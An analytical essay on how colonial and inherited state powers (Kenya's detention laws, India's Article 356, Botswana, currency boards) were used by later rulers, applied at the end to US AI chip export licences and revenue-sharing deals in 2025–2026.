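Kenyatta detained his opponents under a law that the British had written, but he might have written one himself. To know what an inherited power added, we would have to know what the same ruler would have done without it. *Colonialism and Economic Development in Africa* (Heldring and Robinson, 2012) makes the same point about the economic effects of colonial rule. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have compared colonies that inherited different institutions. The later actions of a few rulers who inherited unusually little are also informative.

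### Chiefs, councils and the countryside

Mamdani (1996), in *Citizen and Subject*, makes the best-known case that colonial institutions caused later misrule. He argues that colonial governments gave Europeans in the towns rights under civil law but ruled peasants through "Native Authorities", local governments headed by chiefs who could make rules, judge cases and punish people in the name of custom. After the First World War, Britain barred its own officials from using force in this way, but Native Authorities could still do so if it passed for customary. Mamdani calls the result "decentralized despotism".

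Mamdani argues that independence ended racial privilege in the towns but left most of the rural system in place. Whoever won a national election could then appoint the chiefs, so each election also decided who would rule the countryside, and losing became much more dangerous. Some radical governments abolished the chiefs, but then gave party officials similar powers and used them to force development schemes on peasants. He sees this as the colonial form of power under a new name. The abolition of the chiefs also suggests that a determined government could replace them within a few years.

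The sociologist Matthew Lange tested a related idea in *British Colonial Legacies and Political Development* (2004). He measured the extent of indirect rule in 33 former British colonies by the share of court cases heard in customary courts in 1955. Colonies with more indirect rule later had less effective bureaucracies, weaker rule of law and less democracy. But Britain ruled directly in trading ports and small islands, such as Singapore and Mauritius, which had other advantages that may also explain the difference.

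Lange found that direct rule left behind more trained officials and courts, and that the countries that inherited them did better on average. This is some evidence against the view that inheriting a strong state is the main danger. But his measures can miss the abuses that matter here. Singapore, for example, scores very well on the rule of law despite its long detentions without trial.

Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism*, dispute Mamdani's description of the chiefs. They collected data on 463 "native treasuries", the local bodies that decided how to spend tax money, in eleven African countries that Britain had ruled. The data came mainly from surveys that Lord Hailey, a retired colonial governor, carried out in the late 1940s. For each treasury, they recorded whether the law gave authority to a chief alone, to a chief with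 a council, or to a council alone. They then used anthropologists' studies to work out whether each area had a state before colonial rule, and whether a council had restrained its ruler.

Chiefs ruled alone in 17% of cases, councils ruled without a chief in 48%, and the rest had both. A chief was far more likely to rule alone where a ruler with few restraints had governed before the British came.

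| Before colonial rule | Share of the 463 treasuries | Chief ruling alone, about 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| A state whose ruler had few restraints | 7% | 89% |
| A state whose ruler had to work with a council | 13% | 15% |
| No state | 80% | 11% |

Bolt and colleagues attribute this pattern to cost. Britain sent few officials and needed local people whom others would obey. In eastern Nigeria it tried creating chiefs by giving selected men warrants, but these men were bad at raising taxes and people saw them as illegitimate. After the Women's War, a revolt in 1929, Britain replaced them with clan councils.

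The councils had some real power. Chiefs appointed the largest group of members on only 12% of them, and British officials did so on 3%. In the 325 areas with spending data, treasuries under a lone chief spent about 39% of their budgets on administration, mostly salaries, compared with 18% elsewhere. But councils didn't reliably spend more on schools, clinics and roads.

*Political Constraints in British Africa* (Bolt, Gardner and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft, concluded that the evidence "does not support the hypothesis" that local institutions, colonial or older, caused later despotism. The data are too limited to support this conclusion. They stop around 1950, so they can't show whether places with councils had better government after independence. They also describe the system after two decades of reform, when some of the practices Mamdani condemns had already ended. The study counts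 most Kenyan districts as ruled by a council alone because a council ran the treasury, but headmen there also had their own legal authority. British officials had appointed at least one member of every Kenyan council for which there are data.

Still, the study makes it hard to believe that most new rulers inherited a countryside full of unchecked chiefs. Bolt and colleagues conjecture that the damage came from the central government instead. In their view, colonial rule joined societies with different ways of restraining their leaders into a single country, with one army and one tax system that no village council could control. This fits Kenya, where Kenyatta relied on district officers who answered to Nairobi, though the study doesn't cover those officers.

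In *Africa as a Success Story*, Henn and Robinson (2025) estimate that at most 2% of Africa's political communities before colonial rule were states. They argue that most of the others had deliberately organised themselves to stop anyone from centralising power. If they are right, the colonial inheritance mattered a great deal, because few African rulers could have built a national administration on what existed before it.

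### What the deaths of settlers can show

Studies like Lange's can't easily separate cause from effect, because rich and peaceful countries can afford better institutions. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) looked for something that had shaped colonial institutions but had no other effect on incomes today. They chose the death rates that early European settlers could expect.

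Acemoglu and colleagues argue that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and tried to copy the institutions of home, including secure property and checks on government. In their account, where malaria and yellow fever killed them, colonisers set up "extractive states", whose main purpose was to send wealth abroad, and both kinds of institution lasted beyond independence. If local adults were largely immune to these diseases, as they also argue, the colonisers' death rates should affect present incomes only through institutions.

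"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" measured institutions with an index of how safe investors' property is from government seizure. Old death rates explained more than a quarter of the differences between countries on this index. The main estimate implies that if Nigeria's institutions became as good as Chile's, its income could eventually rise as much as sevenfold. Leaving out Africa, or the four rich settler countries (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), made little difference.

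The economist David Albouy challenged the death rates in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2012), a published comment with the same title as the original paper. He points out that only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had borrowed the other 36 from places they thought similar. They used three rates from French military campaigns in western Mali for seven countries, some as far away as Angola and Uganda. Mali's own rate was 2,940 deaths a year per 1,000 soldiers. It exceeded 1,000 because Acemoglu and colleagues took the death rate from an epidemic that killed about half of one force in two months and multiplied it by six to get a yearly rate.

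Soldiers on campaign also die of disease much more often than soldiers in barracks, and the study had used campaign rates more often for poor countries with insecure property. When Albouy dropped the borrowed rates and accounted for the source of the rest, the link between death rates and institutions virtually disappeared. The method fails without that link because it divides the effect of death rates on income by their effect on institutions, and when the second effect is close to zero, the estimate could be almost anything.

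Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson accepted in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011) that a few extreme death rates could distort the results, but reported that limiting the influence of those rates strengthened the findings. They also thought it arbitrary to discard more than half the sample. The three shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, partly for this work. But Albouy's objections to particular figures are convincing, and the sevenfold estimate deserves much less confidence than its fame suggests.

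Even a perfect version of the study would leave the question about successors mostly open, because it concerns property and income over more than a century and groups courts, laws and civil liberties together. It couldn't show whether Kenya would have had fewer political prisoners if Britain had repealed one law in 1963.

### Rulers who made their own tools

Ghana became independent in 1957 without a permanent detention law like Kenya's. In July 1958, its parliament passed the Preventive Detention Act, which let the government hold a citizen for up to five years without trial. Nkrumah's government detained dozens of opposition supporters within months and hundreds more people in the following years. One of them was J. B. Danquah, a lawyer who had led the independence movement before Nkrumah and who died in prison in 1965. The soldiers who overthrew Nkrumah in 1966 repealed the Act, then issued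 a decree that let them hold his officials in "protective custody".

A British governor had set a precedent for Nkrumah by detaining both him and Danquah under emergency powers after riots in 1948. The political scientist Crawford Young argued that the colonial state served as a model for the rulers who followed. If he was right, later rulers could still follow a departing government's example even if it had repealed its worst laws.

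Guinea's new government inherited even less. Guineans voted against a new constitution for France and its colonies in September 1958, and France withdrew most of its officials within a few months. Many of them took files and equipment. President Sékou Touré had already abolished the chiefs' powers, but his party had committees in villages across the country. His government became one of the harshest in West Africa. It held thousands of prisoners at Camp Boiro in the capital, including Diallo Telli, the first secretary-general of the Organisation of African Unity, who died there in 1977.

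Ethiopia had only five years of Italian occupation. The officers who overthrew its emperor in 1974 set up neighbourhood associations in the towns, and within three years they were using these to hunt down opponents. They killed tens of thousands of people. The officers had inherited the emperor's bureaucracy, so Ethiopia shows only that a state could be repressive without having been founded by Europeans.

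These cases of rulers creating powers they had not inherited are limited as evidence because they all turned out badly. They show that determined rulers could create such powers, but not how many other rulers would have done so. Passing a new detention law requires a parliamentary debate and brings some bad publicity, while using an existing one requires only a signature. A nervous but fairly moderate government might use a detention law it inherited but never pass one itself.

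Some writers accuse the former colonial powers of keeping the old structures in place to protect their own interests. *The colonial and postcolonial state*, a UCL Press chapter that surveys historians' work on decolonisation, reports a recent argument that this is too simple, at least for East Africa. Kenya supports that argument, since Odinga and his fellow ministers fought to keep the administration and police that some British officers wanted to reform. But the inheritance still mattered, because Odinga could not have defended the Tribal Police if the British hadn't created it.

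Inherited institutions didn't always keep their relative strength, either. Broadstreet's *Explaining the Mixed Legacies of Colonial Legislative Institutions* compares the legislatures of the Gold Coast and Kenya. The Gold Coast's legislature had African members from 1850, while Kenya's admitted its first in 1944. In 1940, the Gold Coast seemed more likely to end up with the stronger legislature, but Kenya's was stronger and more stable after independence.

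### Why removing a tool may not change the outcome

People who lose formal power can look for informal power. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models this as a contest between a small elite and a much larger body of citizens. The elite gains power by spending on lobbying, bribes or armed men. The citizens spend nothing, because each of them has too little to gain. Their power varies by chance from year to year, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The stronger side chooses the economic rules, such as whether landowners can hold down wages, and decides whether the country will be a democracy the following year.

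Each member of the elite keeps spending until another pound would bring back only a pound in expected benefits. Winning is worth the same whether or not the country is currently a democracy, so the elite aims for the same chance of winning in both cases. In a democracy it therefore has to spend enough to cancel the citizens' bonus:

Extra spending per member = *η* / (*φM*)

Here *η* is the extra power that democracy gives citizens, *φ* is the power that one unit of spending produces, and *M* is the number of elite members. If there are 100 landowners, each unit of spending produces one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens 50 extra units, then each landowner spends an extra half unit, and the landowners' chance of setting the rules is exactly what it was before democracy.

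Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South. Abolishing slavery and giving Black men the vote removed the planters' formal control over their workers. The planters replaced it with laws that stopped workers from moving, rules that kept them from voting, and lynching. Low-wage plantations lasted well into the twentieth century.

The exact cancellation depends on special assumptions. If money buys less influence in a democracy, or if each extra unit of influence costs more than the last, the elite makes up only part of what it lost. A modest reform can backfire in the model, because a larger bonus for the citizens gives the elite more reason to fight democracy. If the bonus is large enough, the fight becomes unprofitable and democracy can then become permanent. Reform works better if it also reduces the prize. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast the South with England after 1688,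 where Parliament took power from the king and trading monopolies were abolished.

They don't think the model fits Africa after independence, because it assumes that the elite stays the same, whereas in Africa a new elite took over and followed the worst practices of the old one. A new president who takes over an AI licensing office resembles the African case more closely. But the logic of substitution should still apply to anyone who badly wants a result and has several ways to get it. If substitution were complete, the successor could do all the harm without the inherited tool, and *c* would equal 1 in the formula that compared the three views. In practice a ruler has limited money, time and loyal staff, so *c* depends on how much of each it would take to replace the missing tool.

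### Cheap tools and costly ones

Ghana's government needed only a majority in parliament to introduce a detention law, and the soldiers who replaced it needed only a decree. But both could act quickly because Ghana already had police, prisons and courts. Where these exist, *c* for a detention law is probably close to 1, and repealing the law gives little protection unless something stops the next government from introducing another.

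A trained administration was much harder to replace. When the Belgian Congo became independent on 30 June 1960, Africans held only a handful of its several thousand senior civil service posts. The army mutinied within a week, most of the Belgian officials fled, and two regions declared independence by the middle of August. Joseph Mobutu didn't establish his dictatorship until 1965, with a lot of foreign help. The lack of a working state delayed a dictator but protected hardly anyone, because the fighting in those years killed many thousands of people.

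Merchants had spent decades building the networks that bought West Africa's cocoa, finding agents and setting up stores near hundreds of thousands of small farms. The colonial government took over these networks without repeating this work. It gave its board a legal monopoly and licensed the merchants to buy for the board.

Records of people also take a long time to build up, but a later ruler can use them at once. In the 1930s the Belgian administration in Rwanda registered the population and issued identity cards that labelled each adult as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Rwanda's independent governments kept the labels. During the genocide of 1994, militias at roadblocks checked the cards to decide whom to kill. The cards helped the killers most on the roads and in the capital, where people were strangers. Killers in the villages needed them much less, because neighbours usually knew who was Tutsi.

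A rule requiring approval for new AI models resembles the detention law in that a government can write one quickly. Experts who can test a model, and records of who owns which chips, take longer to assemble. But some of these resources already exist in private hands, as the cocoa merchants' network did. Cloud companies, for example, know who rents their machines. Deciding against a central register of AI developers protects those developers less than it seems to if a later government can order the cloud companies to hand over their customer lists.

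## Which limits on inherited power held after independence

Britain usually attached conditions to the powers it handed over. Most of its African colonies became independent with a written constitution, a bill of rights, judges whom ministers could not easily dismiss, and a requirement for special majorities to amend the constitution. Some governments removed these limits within two years, but other limits have lasted for decades under rulers who disliked them. The former colonies therefore offer some evidence about *d* in the earlier formula, the share of a successor's added harm that limits prevent.

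### Kenya's regions and Ghana's assemblies

Kenya's independence constitution divided the country into seven regions, each with an elected assembly, its own taxes and some control over police and schools. The Kenya African Democratic Union (KADU), led by Ronald Ngala, had insisted on this. KADU spoke for smaller ethnic groups, which expected Kenyatta's party, KANU, to win national elections and favour the larger ones.

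The constitution gave extra protection to the clauses KADU cared about most, including those on individual rights, judges and the structure of the regions. Changing them required the votes of three quarters of the House of Representatives and nine tenths of the Senate, where each district had one member. According to Nation's *How Tom Mboya pulled a fast one on Kadu days to self-rule*, Mboya told the cabinet in June 1963 that majorities like these would make the constitution impossible to change. KANU held 67% of the House and 21 of the 38 Senate seats.

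Britain loosened the arrangement before independence. After KANU's delegates threatened to walk out of the final conference in October 1963, Duncan Sandys, the minister responsible for the colonies, agreed new terms with Kenyatta without telling KADU. These weakened the regions and gave the central government more control over the police. Ngala called them "the biggest betrayal in the history of British Colonialism".

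Sandys defended himself in the UK Parliament (1963) three weeks before independence, saying that parts of the earlier agreement were unworkable. If he had insisted on them, he said, either the administration would have broken down or the government would have illegally taken the powers it needed. An opposition speaker, Arthur Bottomley, also thought that such tight limits might have led KANU to throw out the whole constitution. They may well have been right, but only Britain could have held KANU to its promises, and it was about to lose that power and mostly wanted to leave on good terms.

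The limits did work once. When the government declared an emergency in the north-east two weeks after independence, it needed the approval of 65% of the Senate. The legal scholar H. W. O. Okoth-Ogendo, in a paper reprinted by the Constitution of Kenya Review Commission (2003), reports that only 23 of the 38 senators (60.5%) approved it in the first vote, two fewer than required. The government had to negotiate with KADU to get the emergency approved.

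KADU's members began to join KANU, a few at first and then in large numbers, and the party dissolved itself on 10 November 1964. Nation Syndication describes its remaining members crossing the floor in both houses to shouts of "Harambee" (roughly, "pull together"). Kenyatta had a lot to offer them, and within a few years Ngala was a minister and Moi, another KADU leader, was vice president.

The House passed the first constitutional amendment a week before the Senate, which passed it on the day KADU dissolved, according to the dates in Archontology's *Kenya*. The amendment made Kenya a republic with Kenyatta as president, and took away the regions' police contingents, most of their taxing powers and their control of local councils. The constitution had given special protection to the regions' structure but not to their powers, an omission Okoth-Ogendo calls a "fatal oversight". The changes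 took effect on 12 December 1964, a year after independence. A second amendment that month left the regions entirely dependent on government grants.

In June 1965 the government changed the rule for amending the constitution. Proposing this openly would have caused trouble, so its bill deleted the schedule that listed the specially protected clauses. Every clause then fell under the ordinary three-quarters rule, and another part of the bill lowered that threshold to 65%. Parliament later merged the Senate into the House, and in 1968 it abolished what remained of the regional assemblies.

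KANU followed the constitution's procedure throughout, and Okoth-Ogendo describes an "obsession with technical legality" in several African countries at the time. The procedure delayed Kenyatta by about a year. After that, changing the constitution became almost routine. Githu Muigai, in another paper in the same volume, gives the example of Paul Ngei, a friend of Kenyatta's whom a court barred from standing for election for five years. In December 1975 parliament passed an amendment that let the president lift the ban. Parliament took it through all its stages in one afternoon and backdated it to January.

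Under Moi, parliament also weakened the people who could have enforced the remaining limits. In 1986 it removed the job security of the attorney general and the auditor general, with only two members voting against, and in 1988 it did the same to judges. It restored these protections in 1990, after much criticism.

Ghana's regional assemblies disappeared even faster. The 1957 constitution required a two-thirds majority in parliament for amendments, but Nkrumah's party already had one, with 71 of the 104 seats. The regions' main protection was a rule that their assemblies had to agree to changes affecting them. News Central's *How Ghana Lost Its Federalism, Lessons for Others* blames the supporters of federalism for its loss. The main opposition party boycotted the assembly elections in 1958, so Nkrumah's supporters filled the seats, and in 1959 the ruling party voted to abolish the assemblies.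 The boycott was probably a serious mistake, because opposition parties had won most of the seats in Ashanti and the north two years earlier and could have hoped to control the assemblies there.

Both constitutions relied on opposition politicians to refuse consent. Once the opposition has joined the government or stayed away, a rule requiring two thirds gives no protection, and neither does the apparently much stronger rule requiring nine tenths of the Senate.

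### President's rule in India

The Government of India Act of 1935 let voters in British India elect provincial governments, but section 93 let British governors take over those governments' powers. A governor only had to be satisfied that the province could not be governed under the Act. In 1939 the Congress party's provincial ministers resigned because Britain had taken India into the Second World War without consulting them. Governors then ran most of those provinces alone for years.

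Independent India kept this power in Article 356 of its constitution. *Dynamics of Article 356 of the Constitution of India* (2025) says the drafters modelled the article on section 93 but gave the power to the president. FiftyTwo's *Majority Report* says they copied the wording almost verbatim. India's president acts on the advice of the central cabinet, so the party that governs in Delhi can dismiss a state's government and run the state itself, which Indians call "president's rule". Both houses of parliament must approve this within two months.

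Some members of the assembly that wrote the constitution worried about giving a free India this power. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, conceded that politicians could abuse it. But he expected governments to use it only in the rarest cases and hoped it would become a "dead letter", according to Frontline's *A constitutional defence mechanism*.

| Period | Times central governments imposed president's rule | Average per year |
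|---|---|---|
| 1950–64 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1965–69 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1970–74 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 1975–79 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 1980–84 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 1985–89 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 1990–February 1992 | 8 | 3.7 |
| 1995–2021 | 29 | 1.1 |

The figures up to 1992 come from a speech in the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1992). The last row comes from Vision IAS's *S.R. Bommai Judgement (1994)* (2024), a study guide for the civil service exams.

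Ambedkar had hoped that Article 356 would never be used, and for its first fifteen years it rarely was. But Congress then governed in Delhi and in nearly every state, so it had few opponents to dismiss. That changed after 1967, when Congress lost several states. The Janata coalition won the national election in 1977 and promptly dismissed nine state governments run by Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's party, even though she had jailed many of the coalition's leaders during the emergency she declared in 1975. She returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine state governments run by her opponents.

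Under Janata, parliament did restore one limit in 1978, when it repealed a 1975 provision that barred courts from questioning the president's decisions under Article 356. The repeal left judges freer to review such decisions later.

They used it against S. R. Bommai, the chief minister of Karnataka. In April 1989 twenty legislators wrote to the state's governor to say they no longer supported Bommai, but seven soon said they had signed because of a misrepresentation. Bommai offered to test his majority by a vote in the state assembly within a week. The central government dismissed him and dissolved the assembly without waiting for the vote.

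Nine judges ruled on his case, together with those of five other states, on 11 March 1994. The Supreme Court of India's *S.R. Bommai and Ors. v. Union of India and Ors* (1994) set out several requirements:

- The president must have objective evidence that the state's government cannot be carried on under the constitution.
- There must be a real impasse. A problem that the state could put right is not enough, and neither is the victory of a different party in a national election.
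- Courts can examine the evidence, though not the advice that ministers gave the president. If a challenger makes a plausible case, the central government has to show that its evidence exists.

The home minister's summary for the Rajya Sabha (2005), parliament's upper house, adds that the president may not dissolve a state's assembly until both houses have approved the takeover. The delay matters because a dismissed government can return to office only if its assembly still exists. The ruling came too late for Bommai, since Karnataka had held new elections in 1989. Justice B. P. Jeevan Reddy remarked that the power, once expected to be a dead letter, had become the "death-letter" of scores of state governments.

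Vision IAS counts 100 uses of Article 356 before the judgment and 29 between 1995 and 2021. Sharma (2024) counts 121 from 1950 to 2024, fewer than Vision IAS's total for a shorter period. On either count, the average fell from about two a year to about one.

The judges may not deserve all the credit, because the rate was almost as low in 1985–89, before their ruling. *An Analysis of Article 356 in Coalition Era of Indian Politics* attributes the later restraint to the coalitions that governed India from the 1990s. A prime minister who depended on regional parties could not casually dismiss state governments. Parliament also limited the central government. In 1999 the central government took over Bihar but had to give it back within weeks because it lacked a majority in the Rajya Sabha, where state assemblies elect most of the members.

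In 2014 the Bharatiya Janata Party won the first single-party majority in thirty years, and its government's takeover of Uttarakhand in March 2016 gave some indication of whether the court could restrain a strong government. The state's high court ruled against the takeover in April, the Supreme Court arranged a vote in the assembly, and the chief minister won it and returned to office in May. *Article 356* (Singh 2016), written between the high court's ruling and the vote, argued that the courts' precedents did not give adequate relief. But the chief minister was back in office in under seven weeks, whereas Bommai had waited nearly five years for a ruling that did not restore him to office.

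Arunachal Pradesh shows how a party can get round a limit like this. The Supreme Court restored its Congress government in July 2016. By the end of the year nearly all the state's Congress legislators had changed parties, most of them ending up in the Bharatiya Janata Party. Counting uses of Article 356 therefore probably overstates how much safer state governments became.

### Judges in London and money without discretion

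The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a court of senior judges in London, was the final court of appeal for Britain's colonies. A new country could keep it after independence, and its government could then neither appoint nor dismiss the judges who heard final appeals. Kenya kept these appeals at first. A junior minister told the UK Parliament that the constitutional conference had attached particular importance to them, especially in cases about the constitution and individual rights. Kenya's amendment of June 1965 abolished them along with the special majorities.

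Other governments abolished appeals to the Privy Council after losing cases there. In 1965 the Privy Council overturned the convictions of eleven men accused of plotting a coup in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), because parliament had passed a law designed to secure their convictions. Ceylon ended appeals in 1971. In October 1988 the Privy Council condemned the treatment of J. B. Jeyaretnam, a Singaporean opposition leader whom the courts had convicted and struck off as a lawyer. Within months Singapore restricted appeals in cases like his and abolished them for detentions under the Internal Security Act. It ended all remaining appeals in 1994.

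Jamaica, which kept the Privy Council as its highest court, complied with a ruling that limited its powers of detention. In 1974 its parliament created a special court for gun crimes, with a sentence of indefinite detention that only a review board could end. The Privy Council ruled in 1975 that this board, most of whose members were not judges, could not decide how long people stayed in prison. The government then made the sentence a mandatory life term, so the ruling took a power away from officials without helping prisoners much.

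The Privy Council also has no police to enforce its rulings. White settlers in Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule, and in 1968 the Privy Council ruled that their government was holding Daniel Madzimbamuto unlawfully. The government ignored the ruling and kept him in detention.

Currency boards limited governments in a different way, by leaving officials almost nothing to decide. The West African Currency Board, which Britain set up in 1912, issued local money in exchange for sterling of equal value and redeemed it on the same terms. No minister could order it to print money to cover a deficit. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, a successor had no discretion to convert to a new purpose, so it would have to replace the board openly.

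Most governments replaced the currency board. Ghana set up a central bank in 1957 and began issuing its own currency the next year. Nkrumah's government later borrowed heavily from the bank, and in the worst years of the 1970s and 1980s prices more than doubled. The boards had real faults. They couldn't lend to a bank in trouble, and they kept a poor colony's savings in London, as the cocoa board had done with its surplus. A national currency was also a popular symbol of independence. The people who would lose from inflation years later had no obvious way to defend the old rule, and probably few of them saw a reason to.

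France's former colonies kept a stricter monetary system for much longer. Most continued to use the CFA franc, whose exchange rate the French treasury guaranteed. In return, France had seats on the boards of the regional central banks, and for decades the rules capped the banks' lending to each government at 20% of the previous year's tax revenue. Inflation was usually much lower than in Ghana. France wanted to protect its trade and influence, so it had a lasting motive to enforce the rules, but its self-interest also caused much resentment. France resisted devaluation for years while the overvalued currency hurt exporters, and in 1994 the CFA franc lost half its value against the French franc.

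### Botswana

Botswana became independent in 1966 with 22 university graduates and 12 kilometres of paved road. Over the next three decades its income per person grew faster than almost any other country's. It held regular elections, and no army officer took power. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to explain this in *An African Success Story* (2003).

In Botswana, some limits on rulers' power were older than colonial rule. A Tswana chief discussed public business in the *kgotla*, an assembly of adult men who could criticise him openly. Britain took little interest in the territory and left these assemblies mostly alone. Seretse Khama, the first president, was heir to one of the main chieftaincies, and his party combined the authority of the chiefs with the interests of large cattle owners.

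In 1967 Khama's government vested mineral rights in the nation, so his own people, the Bangwato, gave up the diamonds that prospectors had just found on their land. The law removed a likely cause of conflict between regions, but it also gave the central government control over nearly all the country's export earnings. Under Cooper's account of gatekeeper states, that control should have made the presidency worth cheating for.

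Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson think it mattered that Botswana's leaders already owned a lot of property. Ministers and senior officials had large herds, and they wanted secure property and good export prices for themselves. Botswana had a state monopoly on beef exports, much like Ghana's on cocoa, but it paid cattle owners well because they ran the government. Ghana's ministers did not grow cocoa, so they lost nothing by paying farmers badly.

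People without cattle or votes did less well. In 1997 and 2002 the government moved San people out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve, where their ancestors had hunted for thousands of years. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had wrongly deprived them of their land. The government interpreted the ruling as narrowly as it could, letting only the surviving people named in the case return freely.

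Botswana's limits also went untested for a long time, because the same party won every election for 58 years. When it lost in October 2024, the president conceded within two days and his opponent took office peacefully. This is encouraging, but it is the only handover between parties so far.

Lodge (1996), in *State Formation and State Consolidation in Post Colonial Southern Africa*, has a slightly different explanation. He thinks several southern African states, including Botswana, Lesotho and Swaziland, worked better than most because their borders roughly matched those of older kingdoms, which gave them a tradition of legitimate rule. But in 1970 Lesotho's prime minister annulled an election he was losing and suspended the constitution, and in 1973 Swaziland's king repealed his country's constitution. Old borders may help a state function, but they don't seem to be enough to limit its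 rulers.

### Were there people able and willing to enforce the limits?

An obvious explanation for these differences is that limits held where an outside enforcer had the power and the motive to defend them. India's Supreme Court fits this explanation well. Indira Gandhi's government had promoted a judge to chief justice over three more senior colleagues who had ruled against it. In 1976, during her emergency, the court ruled that people detained without trial could not ask a judge to release them. In October 1993, five months before the Bommai judgment, the judges took control of judicial appointments from the government. State politicians with money and lawyers were also ready to bring cases.

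This explanation can easily become circular, because whenever a limit fails we can say afterwards that its enforcer lacked power or motive. To test it fairly, we have to judge enforcers by what people knew beforehand. In June 1963 KADU had enough senators to block KANU and a strong motive to use them, so the explanation predicts that Kenya's regions would survive. That prediction failed within eighteen months, because KANU could offer KADU's politicians more than they would get by resisting. A limit therefore also needs an enforcer that the ruler cannot absorb or abolish. Governments could not absorb the Privy Council by offering its judges ministerial posts, but most could end appeals to it.

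Botswana doesn't fit either, because the people who defended property there were in the government. A broader explanation would be that a limit holds when people who can block its removal would lose by it. They may be judges, foreign treasuries or the ruler's own supporters. Supporters are the least reliable of these after a handover, since the next government may have different ones. If landless people had won power in Botswana in 1980, the former ministers' interest in protecting their herds would no longer have kept the limit in place.

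A handful of countries is too small a sample to settle this, and the largest sample of institutions comes from the United States. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), the political scientist David Lewis studied more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. Congress had insulated some of them from the president, for instance by placing them outside the main departments or putting them under a commission whose members served fixed terms. Insulated agencies tended to last longer. But by Lewis's count, about 62% of all the agencies studied no longer existed by 1997, which is further evidence that powers don't always outlast the people who created them.

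Lewis's result supports Moe's account of why politicians insulate agencies, but it is weaker evidence on whether limits hold. Congress may insulate the agencies it cares about most, which it would defend even without the insulation. An agency can also survive while losing its independence, as the Federal Trade Commission did in 2026.

The same selection problem affects comparisons between countries. Jamaica and Mauritius kept appeals to the Privy Council and have had competitive elections for decades. The court may have helped to keep them democratic, or their governments may have tolerated it because they rarely planned anything it would forbid. A ruler who intends to jail his opponents has a good reason to abolish appeals first, so the countries that still have them will look less repressive even if the court has no effect.

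Some rulers also leave limits alone when they could remove them. In 1996, Lodge noted that Namibia's ruling party had just won enough votes to change the constitution by itself, and thought the prospects for liberal democracy there unpromising. Two years later the party changed it to give President Sam Nujoma a third term. But the amendment applied only to him, he left office in 2005, and later presidents have kept to two terms. No opposition party could have enforced this. Namibia suggests that a limit can sometimes survive because the people it binds choose to respect it, but those who build controls could not rely on that choice.

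Comparing two inherited powers in the same country avoids some of these problems. In August 1942 India's British viceroy issued an ordinance to help crush the Quit India movement, which demanded that Britain leave at once. It let army captains and higher-ranking officers order troops to use force, even to kill, and protected them from prosecution unless the central government consented. In 1958 India's parliament passed a very similar law, the Armed Forces (Special Powers) Act, to fight separatists in the north-east. The new law extended the power to sergeants and corporals, and a later law applied the power to Kashmir.

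India's general stability can't explain why Article 356 became harder to use and the special powers law didn't, because both have operated under the same constitution, Supreme Court and parties. The Supreme Court upheld the special powers law in 1997, adding some rules for soldiers, and the government has hardly ever consented to prosecuting them. The law's victims were mostly villagers in border regions that elect few members of parliament, while Article 356 threatened chief ministers and parties whose support any coalition in Delhi might one day need. The comparison isn't perfect, because the army was fighting real insurgencies and judges tend to defer to governments in wartime.

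Governments have withdrawn the law from large areas as fighting has declined, but it remains in force elsewhere. In 2005 an official committee chaired by B. P. Jeevan Reddy, the judge who had mocked the "dead letter" in the Bommai case, recommended repealing it. By then he had retired from the court and could only advise, and the government kept the law.

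## American controls put to new uses in 2025 and 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he inherited four main controls on AI from Biden: export licences for chips, a plan to extend those licences worldwide, a reporting duty for large training runs, and a small institute that tested new models. Within four months, Trump had ended the reporting duty and his officials had dropped the worldwide plan. They kept the chip licences and the institute but changed the purpose of both. Counting all four controls is fairer than listing only abuses, because it includes the ones Trump gave up. But we can't judge from one handover how often successors put inherited controls to new uses.

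In 2026 Trump's officials also used three older national security laws against an American company, Anthropic. Trump had signed two of them himself in 2018, during his first term, so he was mostly repurposing his own laws. These cases are mainly evidence of what a government can do to AI companies without powers designed for the purpose.

### A share of the money from chip sales

Biden's officials had introduced the chip licences because they thought advanced chips would help China's armed forces design weapons and plan operations. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips, including the H20, for Chinese customers. Trump's officials halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in exchange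 for licences.

A control meant to keep chips out of China would now raise more money as more chips went there, much as the cocoa boards had moved from steadying prices to financing the state.

On paper, the law already forbade this, because the constitution bans taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans fees for licence applications. The companies were best placed to sue, but they preferred paying to losing the Chinese market. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China both objected, but Congress did nothing. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the 15%.

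In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200, with 25% going to the US government. His officials then found a firmer legal basis for the payment. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and the new licensing policy required a laboratory in the United States to test them before they went on to China. A 1962 trade law lets the president put tariffs on imports for national security reasons, so Trump imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they arrived, which made the payment formally a tax on imports. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) calls the arrangement a loophole and reports that it infuriated those who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power.

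Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later described the bargaining to House committees. According to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026), the administration at one point proposed a 50% revenue share, Huang suggested 15%, and he eventually accepted 25%. He acknowledged that the demand was unusual but said Nvidia would comply if the rule went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. The James Madison Institute had warned about this kind of concession.

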